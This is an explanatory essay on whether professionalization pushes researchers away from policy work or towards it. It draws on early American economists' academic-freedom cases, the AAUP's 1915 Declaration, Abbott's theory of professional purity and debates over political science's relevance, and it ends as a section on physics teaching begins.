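# How professionalization affects whether researchers engage with policy or stay technical

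## What professionalization is and how it could change policy engagement

Professionalization is the process by which an activity acquires required training and credentials, paid careers, its own associations and journals, and evaluation by peers. Medicine and law are the standard examples, and most academic research fields have partly professionalized. The process changes what a field's members stand to gain or lose when they advise a minister, campaign for a law or take a government job. As a result, researchers could retreat into technical work, policy work could move to specialists, or researchers could gain a hearing they never had as amateurs.

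The question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) research. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, for instance by studying what happens inside a model or testing what it can do. AI governance is research and practical work on the laws, institutions, standards and company policies that direct AI development. Both fields are young and much smaller than physics or economics, whose longer histories offer a comparison.

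### The parts of a profession

Desmond (2019), in *Professionalism in Science*, describes the sociologist Eliot Freidson's criteria for an ideal profession. It has an officially recognized body of abstract knowledge that takes discretion to apply. The occupation itself controls how members divide the work, who may enter the labour market and with what credentials, and the training that produces those credentials. Its members also profess more devotion to good work than to money. Most of these criteria concern who controls the work. Customers decide what work gets done in a market, managers decide in a bureaucracy, and practitioners decide in a profession, on the grounds that nobody else knows enough to judge.

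*The Professionalization of Everyone?* (Wilensky, 1964) examined the histories of eighteen occupations and argued that autonomous expertise and an ideal of service matter more than the licences, certificates and tenure rules that people loosely take as signs of a profession. But those outward signs are often the easiest for a historian of research to date.

Kinraide's *The Transformation of the Physical Sciences into Professions During the Nineteenth Century* follows four features of a profession: salaried posts, advanced university teaching, specialized societies and journals with reviewers. These rarely arrive together. London's astronomers had a society by 1820, while England's chemists waited until 1841 for a national one. Advanced training mostly passed from a master to individual students until the 1820s, when the chemist Justus von Liebig opened a university laboratory at Giessen,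 Germany, where each student took on a piece of a larger research problem. Kinraide places formal review of every submitted article at the end of the century, but editors at many journals went on choosing papers by themselves for decades after that. Salaries came slowly too. Darwin was independently wealthy, Mendel was a monk, and Einstein worked out special relativity while working as a patent clerk. According to Desmond, full-time research pay grew in the nineteenth century and especially after 1945.

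Historians disagree about when a field became a profession because they look at different parts of professionalization. *Historical professionalism* (2009), an article on the discipline of history, gives several examples. Pim den Boer and Christophe Charle use salaried employment as the test, Gabriele Lingelbach uses education, and Georg Iggers uses the idea of history as a science and its associated methods. These differences matter when explaining changes in policy engagement. If a field's members stopped campaigning twenty years before any of them had a salary to lose, job security cannot be the explanation, though a new training programme might be. It is therefore safer to date each part separately than to look for a single year in which the field became a profession.

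### What counts as policy work

A policy role is any work aimed at public decisions. An epidemiologist who sits on a government's pandemic committee is advising officials. A climate scientist who writes a newspaper article calling for a carbon tax is advocating a measure. An economist who leaves a university to run a forecasting unit in a finance ministry holds a government post. A transport researcher who designs a study to test whether a lower speed limit would save lives is doing policy research, even if she has no contact with politicians.

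People most often confuse advice with advocacy. Advice sets out evidence and options for a decision-maker, while advocacy argues publicly for one option. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes four roles. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he describes a "pure scientist" who wants no part in policy, but he doubts that anyone fits the description for long, since even grant applicants are asked to show relevance. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions for decision-makers; the Swiss science portal naturalsciences.ch gives Switzerland's Covid-19 task force as an example. An "honest broker" clarifies or widens the range of options, and an "issue advocate" narrows it, often to one. Pielke has no objection to open advocacy, but he criticizes "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as a scientific finding.

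He also thinks that committees are better at arbitration and brokering than individuals, who usually default to advocacy. If so, a maturing field might produce fewer open letters and more committee reports, and a historian who counted only the letters would wrongly conclude that policy work had declined.

### From public reason to technique

The historian Theodore Porter (2009) argues in *How Science Became Technical* that people came to regard science as fundamentally technical only in the twentieth century. He calls a field technical when it relies on concepts and vocabulary that matter only to specialists, not merely when it is difficult. In his rough chronology, the alternative ideal of science as public reason had its greatest influence in the late nineteenth century. After 1900 science grew enormously in scale and usefulness, and scientists increasingly preferred "the detached objectivity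 of service to bureaucratic experts" to cultivating an engaged public.

In Porter's account, scientists chiefly changed their audience, from the public to bureaucratic experts. Serving those experts is itself a policy role. A chemist who gives up public lectures to write memoranda for a ministry is still working on public decisions.

Even the retreat from the public may have come later than his chronology suggests. Bowler (2006), in *Experts and publishers*, found that a significant proportion of British scientists wrote popular science in the early twentieth century, when physics and chemistry already had their degrees, societies and journals. In *Science for All*, Bowler adds that their peers were not hostile to this work because they saw it as educational. Scientists began to lose interest in writing it in the 1960s, when wider access to universities shrank the market. These findings concern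 popular science, so they don't show what the same scientists did in Whitehall. They are evidence against any claim that professional scientists stop addressing the public as soon as they have professional standing to protect.

### Three accounts of the effect

On the withdrawal account, professionalization pulls researchers away from policy. Researchers whose posts, grants and reputations depend on other researchers have reason to work on what those people value, which may be a new method more than a ministerial briefing. Desmond notes that some sociologists deny that research is a profession because it has no clients, but an official who asks a researcher for advice is a client in this sense. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) looks back on his study of occupations and repeats its warning that a client orientation undermines colleagues' control of the work. The traditional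 ideal for scientists also favors withdrawal. Doctors profess care for the patient and lawyers profess justice, but scientists profess the disinterested search for truth, which gives them no particular reason to advise a minister and some reason to stay out of campaigns.

On the specialist account, a field of five thousand people can spare some of them for full-time work on legislation, which a field of fifty can hardly do. Freidson expects a profession to organize its own division of labour, among other things. Policy work then continues, but it is done by people who do little else, some of whom may work inside government. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, the government's own technical staffs have become larger and more sophisticated, and the voice of the individual scientist is now "lost in the din". On this view, a physicist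 may stop briefing officials without having lost interest in policy, because someone else now does that work.

Supporters of the standing account expect professionalization to bring researchers into policy, because officials cannot easily judge expertise and so rely on credentials and the opinion of the expert's peers. The history of the American social sciences fits this well. Horvath (2018), in *Ideals of Order*, finds only faint notions before 1870 that routine expertise belonged in American government. By the mid-twentieth century, an approach that began among municipal reformers and the new social science professions was established in federal offices, and President Kennedy could describe the social problems of the day as "technical problems".

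But that kind of standing is hard to win. Wilensky's main conclusion was that very few occupations would achieve the authority of the established professions. To do so, an occupation needs knowledge that is neither so general that any layman has it nor so narrow that it can be reduced to a routine. Even a place in the university may not be enough. Desmond retells how psychiatrists in the 1920s lost a dispute with lawyers over who should decide questions of personal responsibility in court.

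The accounts lead to different expectations about what a historian or a survey should find.

| Account | Individual researchers | Headcounts | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Do less policy work than their predecessors did | Share in policy roles falls; the total falls or lags behind the field's growth | Technical researchers have fewer joint projects with anyone in policy |
| Specialist | Most do none, a minority do it full time | Share can fall while the total amount of work holds or grows | Open: the groups may stay close or drift apart |
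| Standing | More take part, above all those whom peers rate highly | Share and total both rise as the field gains recognition | Close, since many people do both kinds of work |

Much of the practical worry concerns the open entry in the table. Division of labour means policy work continues or grows but passes to specialists, while other members do only technical work. Separation means technical and policy specialists stop collaborating, citing each other or moving between roles. A hospital can safely divide labour between surgeons and radiologists as long as the surgeons read the radiologists' reports before operating.

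### How the same totals can hide different changes

Suppose a field grows from 100 members, 30 of whom do some policy work, to 1,000 members, 150 of whom do. The share has halved, from 30% to 15%, and a critic could fairly say that the typical member is less involved in policy. But a ministry seeking advice now has five times as many people to consult.

The ministry can't tell from either figure how much work to expect. If each of the original 30 gave one day a week to policy, they would supply 6 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time person or of several part-timers combined. The 150 people in the larger field might contribute part-time on the same terms, or they might be full-time specialists.

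| | Early field | Larger field, 150 part-time contributors | Larger field, 150 full-time specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Members doing policy work | 30 (30%) | 150 (15%) | 150 (15%) |
| Time each of them gives | 1 day a week | 1 day a week | 5 days a week |
| Policy work in total | 6 FTE | 30 FTE | 150 FTE |
| Policy work as a share of all work | 6% | 3% | 15% |
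| People who do both technical and policy work | 30 | 150 | 0 |

The same headcounts can reflect either withdrawal from policy or division of labour. If the contributors are part-time, the average member does half as much policy work as the average predecessor did, which is withdrawal even though the total has grown. If they are full-time specialists, the field puts two and a half times as large a share of its effort into policy as it used to, but no technical researchers take part, which is division of labour.

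Showing that policy and technical researchers have separated takes a different kind of evidence, about who works with whom, and growth distorts this evidence too. If members of the early field chose co-authors at random, about 42% of pairs would include one person who does policy work and one who does not (30 × 70, out of 4,950 possible pairs). In the larger field, the figure would be about 26% (150 × 850, out of 499,500). The share of mixed collaborations could therefore fall from 42% to 26% without the two groups avoiding each other. Only a rate well below 26% would suggest that they had begun to do so.

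### Other causes of the same pattern

In the example, it is possible that nobody changed their habits. If the original 30 carry on as before, 120 of the 900 newcomers do policy work, or about 13%, and the whole fall in the share comes from who joined. A field that starts to offer well-paid mathematical posts will attract people who like mathematics. Professionalization may have drawn them in, but it did not make them less interested in policy. Following the same people through their careers helps to distinguish this selection effect from peer pressure, because peer pressure should change what established researchers do, whereas selection shows up only among recruits.

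Government demand is another possible explanation for policy engagement, and it can exist before the profession does. Porter (2020), in *Revenge of the Humdrum*, notes that by the 1830s Europe and North America had a wide range of organizations that interpreted the new statistics and proposed policies based on them. He describes academic social science as more or less continuous with the expertise that developed in state agencies and in reform bodies, where clergy, lawyers and doctors worked alongside scientists. If government demand drives engagement, policy work should rise and fall with wars, crises and new agencies, even in fields whose training and journals stay the same.

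Researchers may also keep quiet on policy because their funders prefer it. *The Myth of Apolitical Science*, an essay in the Rockefeller University campus publication Natural Selections, draws on the historian Audra Wolfe's account of the Cold War, when American propagandists promoted an image of science as free of politics while the Central Intelligence Agency paid for conferences and publications through cover organizations. The essay is a polemic and tells this history secondhand, but the possibility it raises about funders is plausible. Comparing researchers in the same field who have different sponsors would help test it.

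Political repression can silence a field at any stage of its development. In the Soviet Union, according to the same essay, critics of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's official theory of inheritance faced dismissal, prison or execution. Those punishments are enough to explain why biologists kept their objections to themselves, without any appeal to peer review. To distinguish repression from a professional norm against advocacy, a historian can look for whether supporters of the official line kept speaking, since a professional norm should quieten both sides. Repression and professional norms become hard to tell apart when outside pressure helps to create the norm, as it did among the early American economists who gave up advocacy in exchange for job security.

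## How early American economists gave up advocacy for job security

In the 1890s an American economist could lose his post over a speech to a church congregation or a trade union. University trustees decided whether he stayed, and many had a personal stake in the kinds of business that economists proposed to regulate. Other economists could not overrule the trustees, but they could write testimonials, publish an inquiry or help him find another chair. They did so most readily for a man they could present as competent and moderate. Younger scholars therefore had good reason to become colleagues whom others would defend, and over time public restraint became one of the marks of a professional.

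The historian Mary Furner argues that early American economists gave up advocacy for job security in *Advocacy and Objectivity* (1975), a history of American economics, sociology and political science between 1865 and 1905. She describes the first generation of professional economists as constantly torn between needing recognition as objective scientists and badly wanting to advocate reforms. In her account, quarrels among economists and pressure from outside the universities pushed them towards objectivity.

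### A learned society with a political platform

The American Economic Association (AEA) began in 1885 as an organization of reformers. Its leading founder, Richard Ely, then at Johns Hopkins University, had earned his doctorate in Germany and rejected free-trade orthodoxy. Weisberger and Steinbaum's *Economists of the World, Unite!* reports that the original draft of the association's platform called for economic research and "perfect freedom in all economic discussion", and described the state as an educational and ethical agency. This view of the state was a political position, and many economists of the time rejected it.

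The American Economic Association gave up its platform within a few years, probably because it wanted to represent all qualified economists and some of them refused to accept the platform. Fear of sharing the fate of Ely, Edward Bemis and Edward Ross cannot explain the decision, because their conflicts with trustees came later. Those conflicts can help explain why individual economists became more careful.

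### Ely at Wisconsin, 1894

By 1894 Ely was directing the University of Wisconsin's School of Economics, Political Science and History. That July Oliver Wells, the state superintendent of schools and a university regent, attacked him in a letter to *The Nation*. *Sifting and Winnowing* (Herfurth, 1949) reprints the letter, which was published under the heading "The College Anarchist". Wells alleged that Ely had encouraged strikes at local printing firms, had threatened to boycott a non-union printer and was spreading socialism through his books.

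The regents appointed a committee, which held hearings in August. Ely's side mostly contested the facts. A striker testified that he knew of no involvement by Ely. The non-union printer confirmed that Ely had urged him three times to unionize his shop, but said Ely had never personally threatened to take his business elsewhere and had not done so. The union organizer wrote that he had conferred with a man he took for Ely, but his description matched one of Ely's students, who also wore a short beard. Wells eventually conceded that he could not prove some of his main allegations. Prominent economists and educators sent letters supporting Ely, and the university's president reported that Ely's book on socialism led readers away from socialism.

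The regents cleared Ely in September and declared that the university should encourage the "continual and fearless sifting and winnowing by which alone the truth can be found". The declaration became one of the best-known statements of academic freedom in the United States, although Herfurth observes that the hearings had hardly touched on the subject.

The declaration protected opinions and research but left open what the regents would have done if Wells had proved that Ely helped organize a strike. A cautious professor could conclude that he was free to publish unpopular views about labour, but he had much less reason to think he could safely help a union. Ely later became more conservative in his economics, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society. This fits Furner's argument, but Ely may have had other reasons for changing his mind.

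### Bemis at Chicago, 1895

Edward Bemis, one of Ely's former students, was much more vulnerable. President William Rainey Harper of the University of Chicago hired him in 1892, mainly for the extension division, which sold lecture courses to the public. J. Laurence Laughlin, the head of economics, had objected to the appointment. Bemis supported city ownership of gas works and tighter regulation of railroads. In July 1894, during the Pullman railroad strike, he told a church audience that railroads should obey the law themselves if they expected their workers to.

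Local business leaders were furious. Harper wrote to Bemis that he could hardly enter a Chicago club without someone attacking him about the speech, and asked Bemis to take "great care in public utterances" while he remained at the university. The trustees dropped Bemis from the salary list that December. When Bemis left in 1895, he told the newspapers that wealthy interests were behind his departure.

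Collier's *Chicago. The Edward W. Bemis controversy, 1895* reproduces letters and statements that complicate the story. Laughlin was already questioning Bemis's competence in August 1893. In January 1894, six months before the speech, Harper first suggested that Bemis find another post. The university also said that Bemis brought in about $1,000 a year in lecture fees against a salary of $2,500, and that his audience in Joliet had fallen from 124 to 44 over six lectures. Bemis replied that Joliet was his one unenthusiastic audience and that his fees and campus teaching together had covered his pay. He also said that the head of Chicago's gas trust had refused the university a financial favour in 1893 because of him. If so, business hostility also predated Harper's first suggestion that he leave.

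Historians still disagree about Harper's motives. Collier sees the case as largely an internal affair, in which two department heads rejected a scholar trained by Ely. He notes that Harold Bergquist, working from much the same documents in 1972, concluded that Harper had sacrificed Bemis to protect the university. Boyer (2002), in *Academic Freedom and the Modern University*, finds it hard to tell whether Bemis's teaching record was a real reason or an excuse. He quotes Furner's judgement that Bemis was probably costing the university donations, and that Harper's actions were "understandable if not admirable".

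Bemis's colleagues questioned his competence, but they also seem to have objected to his advocacy. In August 1894 Laughlin advised Harper to let the public know that Bemis did not meet the university's standards "in ability and scientific methods", and in the same letter complained that Bemis's views were antagonizing a railroad president. The following year Albion Small, the head of sociology, and a colleague drafted a public statement calling Bemis unqualified for a university position. They complained that he had tried to be judicial but had only managed to be indefinite. Yet Bemis claimed that Small had privately told him he was too closely identified with social movements.

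Professional judgement helped to remove Bemis, although it was supposed to protect scholars from trustees. An outsider could not tell how far that judgement was based on his lectures and how far on his politics. His junior position made him easier to remove. Boyer points out that Harper could do little when Hermann von Holst, a senior historian at Chicago, spoke out against American imperialism. In 1899 Small even helped to lead the faculty in affirming "complete freedom of speech on all subjects".

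### Ross at Stanford, 1900

Edward Ross had also studied with Ely and had been secretary of the AEA. Stanford Magazine's *Watch Your Words, Professor* (2015) describes how he fell out with Jane Stanford, the university's surviving founder. During the 1896 presidential campaign, Ross spoke at a Democratic event in favour of free silver, a proposal to expand the money supply by coining silver at more than its market value. The party also printed one of his letters as campaign material. Jane Stanford wanted him out, but the university's president, David Starr Jordan, persuaded her to accept a compromise that moved Ross from economics to a new chair of social science.

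In May 1900 Ross told a meeting of organized labour that Japanese immigration threatened American living standards and that, if it came to the worst, it would be better to fire on the ships than to let the immigrants land. He had also spoken in favour of city ownership of street railroads. Jane Stanford again demanded his removal. Professors at Stanford had one-year contracts, and Jordan gave in after arguing with her for months. When the decision became public in November, Ross told the newspapers that an economist had a duty to share his conclusions "in a scientific spirit" on subjects in which he was expert.

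Economists meeting in Detroit that December appointed three of their own to investigate. Academe Blog's *The Ross Case* (2014) attributes the inquiry to the AEA, but the investigators named only "the meeting of the economists" as the body that appointed them. E. R. A. Seligman of Columbia University led the inquiry.

The Committee of Economists published its report in February 1901. It found no evidence of incompetence, disloyalty or bad character that would justify dismissing Ross, and quoted Jordan's description of him as "just, moderate and fair". It concluded that Jane Stanford objected to Ross at least partly because of his opinions on silver, immigration and city ownership. Fifteen others endorsed the findings, including Ely. The three investigators admitted that they might lack important facts because Jordan had declined to give his reasons.

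A committee of Stanford alumni, however, found no violation of free speech and blamed Ross for endangering the university's political neutrality. In a statement preserved in the *Ross affair notebook*, the university's side held Jordan responsible for every step and the founder for none.

Ross's case doesn't fit well with the idea that economists defended only restrained colleagues. He had campaigned for a presidential candidate and talked about firing on passenger ships. In the body of their report, the three economists left out the remark about the ships and relied on Jordan's praise of Ross's moderation. The Stanford Historical Society's *How a Stanford Speech Scandal Led to the Invention of Academic Freedom* attributes his removal to his populism, not his racism. His colleagues may have overlooked the racism because many people shared it. The three economists' report cited Jordan's opinion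 that Ross's remarks on immigration were in line with public sentiment.

| | Ely, 1894 | Bemis, 1894–95 | Ross, 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Director of a school, nationally known | Extension lecturer | Professor, former AEA secretary |
| Main complaint | Helping strikers, teaching socialism | Criticizing railroads during a strike; weak lecturing, according to the university | Campaigning for free silver, speeches on immigration and city ownership |
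| Response of colleagues | Leading economists and educators vouched for him | Senior colleagues at Chicago called him unqualified, though some economists elsewhere praised him | Economists published an inquiry in his favour |
| Outcome | Kept his post | Lost it; taught in Kansas, then ran Cleveland's waterworks | Lost it; later held chairs at Nebraska and Wisconsin |

Ely, Ross and Bemis had all supported labour or public ownership, so their politics cannot explain the different outcomes. Their professional standing explains more. Ely and Ross had national reputations, and prominent economists took up their cases, while Bemis was a junior lecturer whose own department heads wanted him gone.

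### The lesson for younger economists

According to Furner, economists were most likely to get into trouble when they appealed directly to a popular audience in support of workers or public ownership. They were safer if they kept to gradual reforms within their own subject and presented them as research findings. Younger economists learned to speak as experts and leave agitation to others. Furner writes that economists also defined their subject more narrowly around markets in the 1890s. Ross's move from economics to social science is a small example of a reformer moving to a neighbouring field.

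Three famous disputes are too few to show how widely the lesson spread. These cases include no count of economists' speeches and pamphlets before and after 1894, so a general fall in advocacy is an inference. Boyer notes that Furner stresses careerism as well as fear of dismissal, and an ambitious scholar might avoid controversy even with a secure job. Furner's argument best explains why public advocacy was riskier for some economists than for others.

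### The bargain of 1915

Economists helped turn these informal expectations into written principles. In December 1913 the national associations of economists, political scientists and sociologists set up a joint committee on academic freedom. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which first met in January 1915, enlarged it into a committee of fifteen. Seligman chaired it, and its members included Ely and the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy, who had resigned from Stanford over Ross's removal.

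The AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure* compared professors to federal judges, whom a president appoints but cannot instruct. It proposed permanent posts for professors and associate professors, and for other teachers above the rank of instructor after ten years' service. Before dismissing anyone, a university would have to put the charges in writing and hold a hearing before a committee chosen by the faculty.

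In return, scholars had to reach their conclusions by scholarly methods and express them with "dignity, courtesy, and temperateness of language". When speaking outside the university, they had a particular duty to avoid hasty, exaggerated or sensational statements. The committee warned that if the profession failed to deal with incompetence and "intemperate partisanship" in its own ranks, outsiders would do so. It claimed absolute freedom for the profession as a whole, but expressly not for every statement a scholar made.

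The AAUP's procedures might not have saved Bemis. When a scholar was accused of incompetence, the AAUP wanted a report from teachers in the scholar's department and related ones. At Chicago, those colleagues had declared Bemis unqualified. A hearing would at least have given him the chance to answer them before he lost his post.

The AAUP committee was more permissive than university presidents had been about professors speaking outside their fields. In December 1900, Harper had listed ways a professor could abuse free expression, including speaking authoritatively on subjects outside his own department. The committee thought it undesirable to limit professors to their specialties in public, and improper to stop them from supporting organized movements. It left for later discussion whether they should run for political office or help manage a party. John K. Wilson, in *The AAUP's 1915 Declaration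 of Principles*, regards the protection of speech outside the university as a radical advance.

The 1915 committee also left room for professors to take sides. It asked teachers to present opposing views fairly and told them they need not hide their own. In *Activism and Objectivity in Political Research* (2023), the political theorist Michael Frazer distinguishes neutrality, which means refusing to side with anyone in a conflict, from a kind of objectivity that requires people to look for evidence against their own position. An activist can be objective in this sense but not neutral. The committee's guidance was much closer to this kind of objectivity than to neutrality.

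Scholars never formally agreed to give up advocacy in return for job security, and the two changes did not happen at the same time. Scholars already had reason to restrain themselves in the 1890s, when many had little protection. The tenure provisions of 1915 were proposals that each university could accept or ignore. The AAUP received eleven complaints in its first year.

### From agitation to advice

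Two decades after Ely's hearing, some professors were still willing to risk speaking out. All five cases the AAUP had recently investigated involved, at least in part, a professor's opinions or political activities outside the university. Social scientists also continued to argue over the principle. *Social Science in the Crucible* (Smith, 1994) describes a fierce debate among American social scientists between 1918 and 1941 over whether to make their work more objective and detach it from its roots in social reform.

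Meanwhile, the AAUP committee reported that legislators and administrators increasingly wanted expert advice, and that professors of economics, politics and sociology were doing more unofficial public service. It argued that officials had to be completely confident that such advisers were disinterested. A reputation for restraint could therefore protect an economist's job and make him more useful to government, where economists later gained a lasting place.

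There is stronger evidence that the kind of policy work that was safe changed, from public advocacy to official advice, than that economists did less policy work overall, so "withdrawal" is a poor description of what happened. Theodore Porter's account of scientists turning from the public to bureaucratic experts fits these economists well.

Bemis went further into government than most. He ran Cleveland's waterworks under a reforming mayor from 1901 to 1909, replacing political patronage with appointment on merit, installing 70,000 water meters and cutting rates. He had lost his job at Chicago, but he now had more direct influence over a public utility than he could have had as a lecturer.

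The change probably mattered more to the economists' former audiences than to public officials. A governor who wanted advice on railroad rates could appoint a commission and invite a professor to join it, but the printers of Madison and the congregation that heard Bemis had relied on economists who were willing to speak to them directly.

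## How training and peer review turn a field towards technique

The economists of the 1890s learned restraint because trustees could dismiss them. In *Status and Status Strain in the Professions* (1981), the sociologist Andrew Abbott set out a theory of how a profession can also turn away from public problems without such threats. He argued that professionals and the public admire different kinds of work, and that professionals drift towards the work their colleagues admire.

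Professionals rank one another by what Abbott called professional purity, meaning how far someone's work deals only with the profession's own abstract problems, without the complications that clients and the public bring. The public ranks professionals by how useful they are against something it fears, such as disease. A family doctor, for example, sees a patient whose chest pain is mixed up with unemployment and a failing marriage. A heart specialist sees patients whom family doctors have already sorted, and can concentrate on the part of the problem that medicine knows how to handle. The patient may be more grateful to the family doctor, but other doctors usually respect the specialist more.

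### Why ambitious researchers might avoid policy work

Abbott's main examples were professions with clients, such as medicine and law, so applying his theory to researchers takes an extra step. Suppose a ministry asks a toxicologist whether it should ban a pesticide. The answer depends on how poisonous the pesticide is, but also on farm incomes, what farmers would spray instead and how soon the minister has to decide. The toxicologist's training covers only the first of these. Other toxicologists will learn little about her ability from her report to the ministry, because much of it isn't toxicology. They would learn far more from a paper on how the compound binds to an enzyme.

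If toxicologists decide which papers in their field get published and who gets a post, a toxicologist has good reason to write the paper first and put off advising the ministry. Those who rise in the field will tend to have made the same choice, and they will train and assess the next generation. Abbott called this gradual retreat from front-line work professional regression. It can happen even if every toxicologist thinks pesticide policy is important.

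A survey could refute the theory. If toxicologists rated government advisers above laboratory specialists, ambitious toxicologists would have no reason to avoid advisory work. If the most eminent members of a field did more policy work than the average member, a concern for purity could hardly be what keeps researchers away from it. And if the amount of policy work changed while training and journals stayed the same, something else would be causing the change.

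Evidence from the legal profession only partly supports Abbott's theory. Rebecca Sandefur's *Work and honor in the law* (2001) compared it with a rival theory, that lawyers respect colleagues who serve powerful clients. She found that purity affected how Chicago lawyers ranked different kinds of legal work, but so did the clients' wealth and power. If researchers think the same way, advising a president could raise a scholar's standing, while advising a tenants' association could lower it.

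Liu (2020), in *Professional Impurities*, also doubts that purity and status always go together. He argues that professionals often accept messy work and sometimes embrace it, and that contact with clients, organizations or politics can raise or lower their status. Abbott's theory therefore applies best to policy work that is messy and brings no prestige of its own.

### Political science and the appeal of method

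Desch (2015), in *Technique Trumps Relevance*, makes a similar argument about his own discipline. He thinks American political science has tried since the early twentieth century to be both a rigorous science and a useful one, and that professional incentives usually favour rigour when the two conflict. In his view, security studies, which deals with war and defence, has suffered most. His book *Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019) develops the argument, starting from the 1890s.

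According to Desch, the most useful academic work on national security has crossed disciplines, and specialization has left such work without a place in any discipline. In the 1940s, Dartmouth College colleagues in the department of Bernard Brodie, later a leading nuclear strategist, told him he belonged in a "department of foreign relations or some such thing". Jackson, who retells this story from Desch's book in *Book Review Roundtable*, says people have told him for a decade that he is a historian, not a political scientist.

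Specialists also tend to take their questions from one another, because to publish in a specialized literature they have to address its debates in its own vocabulary. Desch thinks political scientists are especially tempted by jargon because an educated layperson could otherwise follow most of what they discuss. Wilensky's work on occupations suggests this matters to them because an occupation has little claim to authority if any layman shares its knowledge. Technical language helps political scientists look like experts, but it makes their work harder for officials to read.

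Political scientists who envied the standing of economics and physics came to treat method as the mark of science, and they highly valued statistics, mathematical models and theories that apply everywhere. Government science advisers had similar preferences, and a 1962 report by the President's Science Advisory Committee left out social science that relied on qualitative and historical methods. Desch objects to scholars choosing questions to suit the method, not to statistics or theory as such. For example, a scholar might model bargaining between two identical states because the problem may have a neat solution, rather than ask whether a particular ally would fight, which may not.

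The last part of Desch's explanation is the preference for basic over applied research. Its defenders expect officials to use the findings eventually, as engineers do with the work of theoretical physicists. Desch doubts this happens in the social sciences and wants scholars to take their own work to policymakers.

Peer review reinforces this turn towards technique. Editors send papers to specialists, who can judge whether the statistics are sound but have no special authority on whether a defence ministry needs the answer. Desch quotes a former editor of the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's leading journal, who thought the process favoured papers that satisfy "a narrow range of specialists" over papers of wide interest. Authors also have a reason to leave out policy recommendations. If a reviewer objects that a recommendation goes beyond the data, the author can remove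 the objection by deleting the recommendation, without making the paper less rigorous.

### What a fall in policy recommendations means

Desch relies mainly on the share of articles in the *American Political Science Review* that recommend a policy, which has fallen, and on the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) survey. In that survey, the College of William & Mary asks international relations scholars about their field.

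The political scientist Bridget Coggins agrees that the share of articles with policy recommendations has declined, but she does not accept that scholars have lost influence. In the roundtable, she objects that Desch compares today's average scholar with yesterday's most influential ones. The TRIP results she cites, which date from February 2014 to December 2018, describe the whole field, whereas Desch's history of earlier decades focuses on famous individuals. One of them is Thomas Schelling, an economist whose ideas about bargaining shaped American nuclear strategy, though most professors of his generation never advised anyone on the subject.

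A fair comparison would set Schelling beside the most prominent scholars of recent decades. Coggins names several, including Condoleezza Rice, who became secretary of state, and Stephen Krasner and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who each ran the State Department's policy planning staff. Like Desch's examples, these names can't show how common such careers are. They are still hard to reconcile with a simple version of Abbott's theory, which would predict that such well-published academics stay out of government.

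Coggins also questions whether some of Desch's earlier examples belonged to the profession. Desch treats the strategist Albert Wohlstetter as part of a golden age of academic security studies. But Wohlstetter never finished a doctorate and worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, before the University of Chicago made him a professor in 1964. If he counts as an outsider, universities had less influence to lose than Desch suggests.

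Coggins attributes the decline in recommendations to the field's growth. A handful of journals has become dozens, and most articles now address a small part of a larger question, so their authors are modest about what a government should do. She concludes that Desch is wrong to blame the decline on a turn away from relevance. But such narrow articles are a product of specialization, which Desch also blames. The two disagree more about what happens next. Coggins expects the findings to lead to better policy once someone has combined them. She concedes that academics are generally not very good at doing this themselves, and that many think tanks lean towards the views of their funders.

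In the same roundtable, Peter Dombrowski, a professor at the Naval War College, argues that influence has changed form and that Desch focuses too narrowly on academic findings that pass directly into official documents. Scholars at the war colleges teach mid-career and senior officers, design war games and write reports for the armed services. Some also publish technical work in academic journals and a more accessible version in journals that officers read. Many officials have advanced degrees in social science or law and bring concepts from those fields to their work. Counting the recommendations in one academic journal would not capture these kinds of influence.

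Dombrowski also challenges the idea that technical methods put officials off. In his experience, senior defence officials often want more precision than social scientists can give them. Officers who plan cyber operations, for instance, would love a model that could predict how an adversary will respond. He also finds Desch's two detailed cases unconvincing. Schelling was rigorous and the economist Walt Rostow much less so, but they were equally relevant to policy, so their methods can't have determined whether government listened to them.

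Desch's case is therefore stronger on what political scientists publish than on how much influence they have. Peer review can plausibly explain why a journal contains few policy recommendations, but its contributors may still advise officials elsewhere, or other scholars may have taken over that work. Coggins and Dombrowski both describe a division of labour. Coggins points to the growth of schools of public policy and international affairs, and Dombrowski asks why the discipline shouldn't leave policy to those who want to do it.

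### Why scholars return to policy in wartime

Desch claims that war reverses the trend. He says scholars try harder to influence security policy during a war, when officials also look harder for experts, and make less effort once peace returns. This is a problem for any theory that relies on professional incentives alone, because American universities kept their departments, doctorates and journals in 1941. If scholars still did more policy work, government demand must have outweighed their colleagues' preferences.

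Desch can reply that professional incentives determine what scholars do after the emergency, when they no longer have a pressing reason to ignore those incentives. To test this, a historian would have to compare two peacetime periods. If professionalization has an effect of its own, scholars should have been less involved in policy in the quiet 1990s than in the quiet 1920s, when the discipline was younger. If only demand matters, they should have been about equally involved in both decades.

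Some of the decline in peacetime clearly began outside the profession, with decisions that peer reviewers did not make. The historian John Maurer, another contributor to the roundtable, describes a fellowship programme that Navy Secretary John Lehman set up in the 1980s to bring political scientists and historians to the Naval War College. The fellows came willingly and wrote well-known books there. The programme ended soon after Lehman left office because, as Maurer tells it, later naval leaders saw little value in it. Maurer also repeats Samuel Huntington's story of a university president who vetoed a professorship in security studies after the Cold War, saying nobody needed the subject any more.

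Jackson, who finds Desch's history broadly convincing, notes that the complaint is old. Brodie's department rejected his kind of work in the 1940s, at about the time Desch's golden age was beginning. Since the prejudice already existed in the best years, it can explain why later years were worse only if it grew stronger or other sources of support grew weaker.

### How crowded classrooms changed physics

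Training starts before people have chosen a research career, while reviewers and hiring committees mostly deal with them afterwards. Training can make a field more technical without anyone intending it. Kaiser (2020), in *Quantum Legacies*, found this in how American physicists taught quantum mechanics before and after the Second World War.

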